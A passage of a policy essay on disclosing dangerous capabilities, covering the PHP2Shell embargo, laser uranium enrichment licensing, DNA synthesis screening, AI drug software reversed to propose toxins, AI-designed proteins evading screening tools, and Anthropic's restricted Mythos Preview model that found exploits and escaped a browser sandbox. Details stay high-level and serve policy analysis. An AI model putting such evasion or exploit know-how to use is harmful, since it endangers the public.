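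The team also uses a restricted OpenAI system to help test reports and group duplicates, and earlier in the year it had access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was then leading in security work. A person still makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch. Barron (2026) announced in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that the Foundation had also hired Scherzer on a short-term basis to help with the influx. Six weeks later, he uploaded the emergency fix at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

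#### The broken embargo

The secret lasted until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Copies spread after Calif deleted it. The PHP team moved the release forward by a day and told users to prepare, but it was still packaging the patch and could not release it immediately.

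Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a business software supplier that had received the patch under the embargo, gave it to its customers ahead of everyone else. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the patch while other PHP users were still waiting. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified shipping early. Barnes (2026) replies in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports "don't hold up".

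Lorenc may have had some reason to worry. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patch. But the attempt doesn't show that the attack worked, and the Foundation had found no working attack code among the samples circulating on the evening of 20 October. Shipping early protected Chainguard's customers but put everyone else at greater risk. The same temptation to put one's own interests ahead of the group's weakened Responsible Care. The usual penalty for breaking an embargo is exclusion from the next one, which hurts a company that sells prompt security updates.

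#### From patch to attack

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that large-scale attacks began shortly after the release. Similarly, when a flaw in the website software WordPress was disclosed in July 2026, attack tools were public within hours, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026). A 30-day delay before publishing details gives users little protection if attackers can work out the details from the patch the same day.

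Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they updated PHP. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. One survey found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that the PHP project no longer fixes.

By the end of October, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacking. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that by December people were debating whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of a disaster doesn't settle the debate, because it could mean that the warnings worked or that the danger was exaggerated.

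*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. This seems right, since the first known attack attempt came in October, though a human developer had seen the early signs two years before. On 19 November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

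### Where the analogy stops

An AI developer whose model is good at finding software flaws can closely follow standard disclosure practice by reporting each flaw to the people who maintain the software. But patching one program does not remove the model's ability to find flaws in others. The developer might also have thousands of flaws to report, and if it sends them faster than volunteers can check them, the most dangerous one may be left waiting.

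Other capabilities have no obvious vendor. If a model could help a beginner make a virus more contagious, for example, the remedy might be a new vaccine, better hospital ventilation and stricter checks on DNA orders, which would involve many organisations and take years. Safeguards on the developer's own model only delay misuse, and if people have already downloaded the model, the developer cannot recall it.

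A 90-day disclosure deadline pressures a software vendor because the vendor can avoid embarrassment by writing a patch before the flaw is published. Publishing the details of a capability that nobody can defend against would mostly hurt the public, so no responsible finder would carry out the threat. A deadline could still work for smaller steps, such as telling the government that the capability exists or briefing vaccine makers.

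Someone also has to set the disclosure deadline. The person who finds a software flaw is often an outsider with no stake in the product, but a dangerous AI capability may be known only to the developer's own staff. PHP's developers were in that position in 2024, when no one outside the project was tracking how much time had passed.

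## Laser uranium enrichment and the undisclosed proliferation assessment

Researchers who find a software flaw can usually choose whom to tell, but United States law requires inventors of nuclear technology to report certain discoveries to the government. In 2010 a society of physicists proposed also requiring companies that wanted to build certain nuclear plants to assess whether their technology could help spread nuclear weapons, but the regulator refused.

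Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs depend on. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5 per cent for most power reactors and to at least 80 per cent for a practical bomb. A method that needed a smaller building and less electricity would worry people who look for secret weapons programmes, because size and power use can reveal a hidden plant.

### How a private invention became secret

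The Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, a way to enrich uranium with lasers. In a chapter of Harris's volume on dual-use technologies, the nuclear policy analyst James Acton writes that the work seems to have begun as a purely private enterprise. The US government wanted a replacement for its old enrichment method, and a treaty with Australia allowed the technology to move to the United States. USEC, a company the government had created to lead American enrichment, then helped pay for the work.

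The State Department assessed the risk of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, before the transfer in 1999. A private company had invented the process abroad, but the US government classified details of it.

Different rules apply to inventions made in the United States, as the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). Anyone who discovers something useful for producing enriched uranium or plutonium must report it to the Department of Energy, unless they have applied for a patent. The department then tells the inventor which information is secret. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see the secret information, and those who break the rules can face criminal penalties.

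Classification therefore gives private inventors a reason to keep quiet, on top of the legal and commercial risks that discourage other developers. Once the process is classified, the inventor can no longer show it freely to investors, hire engineers without clearances to work on it, or sell it abroad without the government's approval. A large company can probably cope and may even benefit, since the same rules help keep its trade secrets from competitors. Someone working alone has more to lose, and so more reason to hope the government never hears about the discovery.

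Secrecy can also hinder inspections. In 2013 the NRC and the Department of Energy were still studying whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, could meaningfully inspect a laser plant without seeing classified information. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem at chemical plants by letting them cover sensitive equipment.

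### The company's seven-page assessment

Few people expected much of laser enrichment. In 1999 USEC abandoned the American laser programme after 27 years and more than $2 billion, and in 2003 it decided that SILEX was too expensive as well. General Electric acquired the rights to SILEX in 2006 and merged its nuclear business with Hitachi's in 2007. In 2009 their venture, Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), applied for a licence to build a commercial plant in Wilmington, North Carolina.

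Acton set out the questions that anyone judging the risk would have had to answer. A profitable plant might encourage other countries to develop laser enrichment, even if GLE kept every detail secret. The method might also be used to make bomb material in a plant that was harder to find. But if the United States refused a licence, Silex Systems might take its technology to another country. Acton did not think the right decision was obvious, and some of the answers depended on classified information.

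GLE produced its own proliferation assessment but did not publish it. According to a Global Security Newswire article that Acton cites, the report was seven pages long, and three of those pages were biographies of its authors. The article's headline said that the report discounted the risk, so the public could learn the conclusion but not the reasoning. The NRC states that GLE wrote the assessment for its own corporate purposes and left it out of the application, and that the NRC did not consider it. The NRC issued the licence on 25 September 2012.

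### What the physicists asked for

By then the American Physical Society (APS) had been trying for two years to change the rules. Physics World's *US physicists call for change in nuclear licensing* (2010) reported the society's fear that smaller and more efficient ways of enriching uranium would make proliferation more likely. On 10 November 2010 Francis Slakey petitioned the NRC on the society's behalf for a one-sentence rule that would require anyone applying to build an enrichment plant to include an assessment of the proliferation risks. The rule would also cover reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

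The society argued that the NRC considered proliferation in separate parts of each application and never assessed it as a whole. The society also cited GLE's report as evidence that the rule would be practical, because the company had written it without revealing secrets, delaying the project or adding much to the cost. This was a weak example. If the report really had only four pages of analysis, it doesn't show that a useful assessment would be inexpensive.

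The NRC heard from 2,389 people and organisations. Most sent identical emails in support, 50 wrote their own supporting letters, and two wrote in opposition. NRC staff recommended refusal on 25 October 2012, a month after GLE received its licence, according to *Addressing Proliferation Concerns within the Existing NRC Regulatory Framework*. The commissioners agreed on 22 May 2013. In the memo recording their vote, *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013), they also told staff to review the rules periodically to make sure they were adequate for enrichment technologies the NRC had never licensed.

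The petition included three questions that an assessment might answer. The NRC responded to each, but its answers were mainly about plants under American supervision:

| The society's question | The NRC's answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone easily alter the design to divert nuclear material? | Licensed plants must account for their uranium, and inspectors check that they do not enrich it too far | Whether someone could do so in a country without such inspectors |
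| Could someone build and run a plant without being detected? | The NRC knows of no such technology, and GLE's plant would be large and leave traces in the environment | Whether a much smaller plant, built only for weapons, could stay hidden |
| Does the technology need unique parts that would reveal a plant and be easy to track? | Export controls and cooperation with other agencies deal with this | Which parts they are |

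On the second question, the NRC pointed out that GLE's plant would need nearly 100 acres and about as much energy as a plant using centrifuges, the standard technology. Its main building would cover about 600,000 square feet. But GLE designed the plant to sell reactor fuel, and a government that wanted a few bombs would not need one so big. One person wrote to the NRC that even an inefficient pilot plant could be a serious proliferation risk.

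### Who had weighed the risk

The NRC's main reason for refusing was that a company has no access to secret intelligence, so it cannot write a meaningful assessment. This is persuasive in part, because GLE could not know which governments were trying to obtain laser technology or how good their engineers were. But it knew its own process better than almost anyone else, including which parts were hardest to make and how someone might modify the equipment. Officials could have combined that information with their own intelligence.

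The NRC also argued that other parts of government had already assessed the proliferation risk. The State Department did consider SILEX in a 1999 assessment, but such an assessment is about whether an agreement with another country has adequate safeguards. The NRC itself acknowledges that it does not address the licensing of plants in the United States. The assessment was also 13 years old when GLE got its licence.

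Nobody had to assess whether a successful plant would inspire imitators. The NRC said that it does not consider whether a licence might show that a technology works. In Acton's account, the White House and the departments under it ignored the issue, and most of Congress took no interest. The risk of imitation is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Keeping the assessment secret would not prevent it, because a company cannot hide that it is running a profitable enrichment plant.

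Supporters of the petition reminded the NRC of A.Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from his employer, the European enrichment company URENCO, and secretly spread the technology. The NRC replied that it already required background checks, restricted access to secrets and inspected plants. These measures make SILEX harder to copy, but they cannot stop another country from developing its own version.

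Another objection is that publishing an assessment could help proliferators. The NRC did not base its refusal on this, but the danger is real for some of the contents. A list of the parts hardest to obtain would help customs officers spot suspicious orders, but a secret programme could also use it to decide which purchases to disguise. However, the society had asked only that companies submit their assessments to the NRC, which already handles classified material. A public version could have left out the sensitive details. The Department of Energy had done something comparable in 1999, when it assessed the proliferation effects of a plan to treat used nuclear fuel, using three technical and four policy factors.

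The society called the decision "unfortunate". In its statement *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation* (2013), Slakey said that the rule would have had an immediate benefit. This was probably an overstatement, since a company could have complied by submitting a few reassuring pages. To be useful, the rule would also have needed minimum standards and a reviewer with access to intelligence.

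### The second licence

GE Hitachi never built the Wilmington plant. GLE gave up the licence on 5 January 2021 as part of a change of ownership, according to the NRC's page *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*. Silex Systems now owns 51 per cent of GLE, and Cameco, a Canadian uranium company, owns the rest. In June 2025 GLE applied to build a different plant in Paducah, Kentucky, next to a site where the Department of Energy stores uranium left over from earlier enrichment.

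The NRC's draft *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (2026) lists non-proliferation and IAEA safeguards among the issues outside its scope, although people raised them during the consultation. An environmental review may not be the best place for them, and the NRC reviewed the plant's security separately. But the society had wanted a single document covering the proliferation questions, and the NRC still did not require one.

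Opponents had little success in getting a hearing. In July 2026 a licensing board turned down requests from a local resident and the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, finding that neither had shown they were directly affected. WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026) reports that the council was worried about air, land and water and appealed. In August the commissioners also cancelled a separate hearing that they had planned to hold on the application whether or not anyone opposed it (*Global Laser Enrichment, LLC (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)*, 2026).

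On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed the plant after a 16-month review, two months ahead of schedule. The licence allows up to 6 million units of enrichment work a year, enough to fuel about 60 large reactors. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that GLE has not yet made a final decision to invest. The company hoped to start operating in 2030. Until a plant makes money, nobody can test the physicists' prediction that commercial success would attract imitators.

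The Department of Energy has an interest in the plant's success because it helps fund GLE and the plant would process the department's leftover uranium. The department is also one of the agencies the NRC relies on to judge proliferation risks. Its officials may judge those risks fairly, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

### What reactor exporters agreed to

In September 2011, while the petition was still pending, GE Hitachi and competing reactor vendors, including Westinghouse, Areva and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, adopted the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, had brought the vendors together. The principles are voluntary and cover safety, security, the environment, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation and ethics.

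Under the principles, vendors share information mostly with their customers, who need it to run reactors safely and guard them. Vendors also meet to discuss how they apply the principles. On non-proliferation, they promise to favour designs that are harder to misuse and to allow for IAEA safeguards when they design a plant. They do not promise to publish an assessment of how their technology could help someone make a weapon.

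These commitments were easier to accept than the physicists' proposal. They applied equally to competing vendors, and a serious accident at one vendor's reactor would hurt sales for all of them, much as it would hurt the operators who submit to peer review. The physicists' proposal would have required a proliferation assessment from the few companies seeking a licence for an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and a frank assessment could have given opponents a reason to block the plant.

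Every NRC-licensed enrichment company that held classified material promised to protect it more strictly than the regulations required, and the NRC made those promises binding through the companies' licences. The companies had a commercial reason to agree, because guarding classified information also protects their trade secrets.

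## Gene synthesis companies and AI design tools

Companies that make DNA to order have mostly not been subject to the secrecy rules that govern laser enrichment. A customer sends a sequence, which is an ordered list of the DNA's chemical units (nucleotides), and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Most customers are doing ordinary research, but a sequence can also come from a dangerous virus or a toxin, so these companies are well placed to stop some attempts to make a biological weapon. In 2009 the largest companies agreed to check what they were selling and to whom. More recently, two groups of AI researchers had to decide how to report related discoveries. One found that drug-design software could propose thousands of poisons, and the other found that AI-designed proteins could get past the DNA companies' checks.

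### Why DNA companies began to screen

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), by Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, traces American screening to a series of reactions to events. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, and within a few years private developers had written screening software that gene synthesis companies could choose to use. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. The segment was far too short to be dangerous, but the order drew considerable attention to screening, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by the US research consortium EBRC.

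The industry's first attempts to organise were fragile. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that companies set up a way to report suspicious orders to the FBI in October 2007, but the group behind it relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. Five German companies had formed another association in April 2007. A year later, its members agreed not to compete on biosecurity and pledged to develop a screening system together.

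Gene synthesis companies competed over how to screen orders. In 2009 two of them, DNA2.0 and GENEART, proposed a cheaper, largely automated method, which critics saw as a step towards weaker standards. That November both joined Blue Heron Biotechnology, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common screening protocol. The US government was drafting its own voluntary guidance at the time, so the consortium also gave the companies a chance to show they could manage the problem themselves.

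### What members share

The protocol has five parts: screening sequences, screening customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting suspect orders, and obeying the law. When a customer orders a gene, the company compares the gene's complete sequence with a database of regulated pathogens that the members built together, as Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* explains. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert examines it and may ask the customer what the gene is for. The company then fills or refuses the order, and can report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

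Reporting an order is closer to incident reporting than to capability disclosure, because the company tells the authorities what a customer tried to buy but reveals little about its own technology. Members probably found the agreement easier to accept because they could report an order without exposing trade secrets or admitting fault.

EBRC notes that a company must demonstrate its screening to join the consortium, but the consortium does not test it again. A member's screening could therefore get worse without anyone noticing. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness.

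The consortium's founders said they had about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, yet a later statement on SynBioBeta also puts its share at about 80 per cent. If both figures are right, recruitment has only kept pace with the industry's growth. Both figures come from the consortium itself, and because they measure capacity, the remaining 20 per cent could include many small companies.

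Monrad and colleagues (2026) work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they say they want more than 80 per cent of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Another of their goals is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that policies and public disclosures should leave a would-be attacker unsure which companies might let an order through. This makes it harder to enforce a safety-first norm. Naming a company that doesn't screen would embarrass it, but would also tell attackers where to order. A regulator or the other members could confront the company privately, but then customers would have no reason to leave.

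### The cost of screening

Screening costs money mainly because people have to check the software's false alarms. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders a month and its software flags 500. If an expert earning $60 an hour spends an hour on each, the company pays $30,000 a month, or $3 per order. A rival that skips the checks can charge $3 less, which is 1 per cent of the price of a $300 order but 10 per cent of a $30 one. As better technology makes DNA cheaper, companies that screen therefore become less competitive, unless screening gets cheaper too.

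The US government accepts that this is a problem. The preamble to its latest policy describes responsible firms having to compete with firms that skip safeguards, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law that would cover the entire US market. Like the chemical makers that supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, they already bear most of the cost and would gain if their competitors had to bear it too.

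GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June 2026 scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials publicly called for compulsory screening and record-keeping for gene synthesis. The signatories included leaders of American DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The AI executives' support is welcome but weak evidence that they put safety first, because the duty they asked for would fall on another industry. That duty would also make a dangerous answer from one of their models less likely to lead to a real pathogen.

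### Screening rules in 2026

In April 2024, the United States adopted a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money and relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027.

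Laboratories with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screening service that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified;
- verify who its customers are;
- report flagged orders to federal authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

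NIST will also send adversarial test orders to the screening services and suppliers, which fixes the gap that EBRC found in the consortium's rules. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

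The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The list fits reasonably well with strategic ambiguity, because a company missing from it may still screen its orders. Someone looking for a careless supplier would learn only which companies to avoid.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), which draws on coverage in Science, reports that biosecurity researchers have mixed views of the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold still leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, since the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them.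 She also notes that people can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, so she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

The policy's biggest omission is that it doesn't cover anyone without federal funding. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and a future president could withdraw the policy. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require all companies selling to US customers to screen, with audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants Congress to combine the bipartisan bills now in both chambers and pass the result early in 2027.

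Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a new biotechnology law, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign companies want to sell in the US market. This is plausible for large exporters, but the rules would put no such pressure on foreign companies that sell only in their own countries.

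### A drug company's thought experiment

DNA companies can check orders against a list of known hazards. In 2021, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, showed that AI could propose hazards that are not on any list. The company uses AI to search for new drugs, and its software normally avoids toxic molecules.

The company first considered weapons uses when Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited it to give a conference talk on how people might misuse AI drug discovery. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* explains that Switzerland started the conference series in 2014 to monitor whether advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and three co-authors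 later admitted in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us", even though they had worked on neurotoxins.

To prepare the talk, the researchers reversed the software's aim so that it looked for toxic molecules. Ekins reports in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold in less than six hours on the company's own server. These included known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The team made none of them and did not check whether anyone could. Fabio Urbina, who led the work, told Scientific American in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

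#### Whom the authors consulted

Two of the four authors specialized in dual-use problems: Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. Spiez reviewed and approved the text before submission. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins says the team first tried the journal Science. Nature Machine Intelligence then put the article through several rounds of comments. The authors had already censored themselves, but the editor and reviewers cut further details. Readers of the published article could not see how the team had done the work, although reviewers could.

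After five months of this, the journal accidentally published the article before telling the authors, so despite the earlier care, they had no chance to prepare officials or journalists for its release.

A Swiss government laboratory knew about the result before the public did, but most other officials seem to have learned of it from the article. Ekins reports contact with White House staff in March 2022, the month the article was published. By June he was speaking to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, and had been invited to a workshop involving the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. The FBI also called him. Companies approached him with business and collaboration ideas, so the disclosure may have helped the firm commercially.

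#### What critics said

In *A different shade of grey* (2022), the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay argues that the paper exaggerated the danger, because anyone who designs drugs by computer already knew the software could be reversed. Designing a molecule is only a small part of making a weapon. The software could not predict whether anyone could produce a molecule affordably, or whether it had the other properties a weapon needs. He adds that someone who wanted a chemical weapon would not need a new one, because the old ones are lethal enough.

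He also objected to the publicity because he expected headlines about killer AI to bring regulation that would hinder medical research without stopping a determined attacker. The paper had called for a hotline to the authorities and restrictions on access to such software, including its authors' own, but he thought it had not shown that there was a problem to solve.

Von Csefalvay argues persuasively that there is a gap between a list of molecules and a weapon. The figure of 40,000 is easy to misread because it counts untested predictions. But his claim that experts already knew about the risk fits poorly with the company's experience. Its staff had worked in the field for decades without thinking about misuse, and the officials who contacted them evidently found the result worth discussing. The people responsible for preventing misuse may not know about a risk that is technically obvious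 to specialists.

The publicity also created an attention hazard, because people could learn from it which kind of software to misuse, even though the method was withheld. Ekins seems unsure that he made the right choice. In his slides, he credits publication with increasing engagement on dual use, then asks, "should it have even happened?" He now advises researchers to weigh benefits and risks before starting such work, when they can still decide against it.

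### Testing the screening software

Screening software looks mainly for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AI can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different while its function may stay the same. In the Paraphrase Project, a team led by Microsoft investigated whether DNA companies would recognise the redesigned versions.

For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies. According to heise online's *Study*, they used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems. The researchers did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins.

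The screening tools missed thousands of variants. The team and the software makers then wrote patches, and in a second trial the tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering site GlobalSpec. The first figure covers all the variants and the second only those judged most dangerous, so the two are not directly comparable, but the improvement was still large enough to matter.

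The remaining 3 per cent is harder to interpret. Even a low miss rate is worrying, because an attacker needs only one success. But a redesigned protein may not work at all, and nobody can be sure without making it, which would itself be dangerous. This uncertainty affects most claims about AI and biology. Testers can check whether software writes working attack code by running the code on an isolated computer, but they have no equally safe way to test a toxin.

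In a 2026 follow-up, the team tested whether four patched tools could recognise redesigned proteins from short fragments of their genes. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports that two could do so reliably with fragments of 50 nucleotides, exceeding the US framework's standard. The other two improved after upgrades. Even so, Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, concludes that the industry urgently needs other ways to screen. A tool that looks for resemblance to known proteins may miss a harmful one that is unlike any of them. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge.

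#### Who heard first

The team largely followed the practice of coordinated disclosure in software. It told the makers of the screening tools early because they had to take part in the tests and write the patches. Microsoft also alerted the US government before publishing. The article appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, after the patches were in use. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account of the project by Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, describes it as a joint effort across several sectors.

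Affected companies had good reason to cooperate, because admitting a flaw is much less risky when several competitors share it and a fix is ready. Integrated DNA Technologies, a co-founder of the IGSC, has publicised its part in the study and says that companies must keep evaluating their screening tools.

#### Who can see the data

Scientific journals normally expect researchers to release enough data for others to repeat their work. In this case, the full data could have helped someone choose variants that the screening tools miss. The researchers gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, an independent biosecurity organisation based in Geneva, and Science agreed to publish the article on those terms.

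A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS and explains who they are and what they need it for. Experts review the request, and if they approve it, the researcher signs an agreement on how to use and protect the material. IBBIS divides the material into tiers according to how much harm it could do, so someone who needs only a summary of the results does not get the software that produced the variants. The arrangement also allows for releasing material that has stopped being dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

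This improves on the drug company's approach, in which the journal's reviewers saw the method but other researchers had no formal way to ask for it. It also takes the decision about access away from Microsoft, which might be tempted to refuse its critics. However, IBBIS is not fully independent, because Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the article, worked there. The system also protects only what this team produced. The team used open-source AI tools, so a skilled group could create its own variants without asking anyone.

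### Managed access to biological data and models

That weakness has led researchers to consider earlier controls, on biological AI models and the data used to train them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose AI, biological data, specialised biological AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate prevention problems. The distinction is useful because owners have more control in some cases than in others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who uses it and cut them off, but the company can do neither once people have downloaded the model. Dangerous data can spread further still, since anyone who has it can train a new model.

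Ekins suggests waiting lists for new models, access through an online interface instead of a download, and methods of training on encrypted data that the developer never sees. He also wants authors to state in their publications how others might misuse their work. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals could restrict its software easily because it was a commercial product. University groups would give up more by restricting access, because they often release their models openly so that others can check and improve them.

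NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's early demonstration of a hidden mark in AI-generated protein sequences and structures that does not impair how the proteins work. A DNA company could check orders for the mark and examine marked ones more closely. But the mark would show only that a protein came from a participating AI tool, which is true of many harmless proteins, and it would be absent from anything designed with other tools. It could supplement screening, but the company would still have to judge what the protein does.

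*Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* argues that DNA companies should not be the only barrier to misuse, and recommends applying "know your customer" rules to the whole synthetic biology supply chain. That chain could include developers of biological AI models. A developer that questions its users may then lose them to one that doesn't, a problem DNA companies have long faced.

### Who paid and who had to speak

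| Disclosure | Who bore the cost | Who gained | Was anyone obliged to speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene synthesis companies reporting suspicious orders | Members, which pay for screening and may lose sales to cheaper rivals | The public, and members' reputations | Not under the 2009 agreement, which was voluntary; new US rules require it of approved suppliers |
| Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' toxic molecules | The company, in staff time and risk to its reputation | Officials, who learned of the risk; the company, which attracted business interest | No |
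| The Microsoft-led screening study | Microsoft for the research, and software makers for the patches | DNA companies, their customers and the public | No |

The DNA companies have the best claim to have put safety first, because they have paid for screening since 2009 while some competitors have not. Their experience also shows the limits of a voluntary norm. The leading companies followed it, but they could not impose it on the rest and eventually asked the government to do so.

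The companies that made the two AI disclosures lost much less by doing so. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did not have to withdraw its software, and Microsoft was reporting a flaw in other companies' screening tools. Neither case shows what a developer would do if the truth about its main product threatened its sales. Both cases also began by chance or curiosity. No rule would have required anyone to look for these problems if Spiez had invited a different company or Microsoft's researchers had chosen another project.

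In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research that also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that everyone involved, from scientists to funders, would be accountable for assessing and reporting such work, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The duty to assess matters as much as the duty to report, because Ekins and his colleagues had nothing to report until someone asked them to look.

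## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability announced and a model withheld

When a dangerous capability belongs to a model that an AI company hoped to sell, the company has a harder choice than Collaborations Pharmaceuticals or Microsoft had. It can choose restricted release, giving the technology only to selected users while defenders prepare. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at hacking, and publicly described what the model could do.

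### An early attempt with GPT-2

OpenAI had tried something similar in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible paragraphs. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two outside researchers had trained and published a copy of about the same size.

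Some researchers called OpenAI's caution a publicity stunt. The argument was hard to settle because nobody could measure how much harm fake text would do, whereas claims about hacking are easier to test.

### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three examples that the developers had already patched:

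- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem.
- Several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, let someone with an ordinary user account take complete control of a machine.

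The same day, the company's security researchers published more evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a malicious web page can do, so these attacks alone would not have taken over a normal computer. In a separate case, however, the model escaped a browser's sandbox by combining four flaws.

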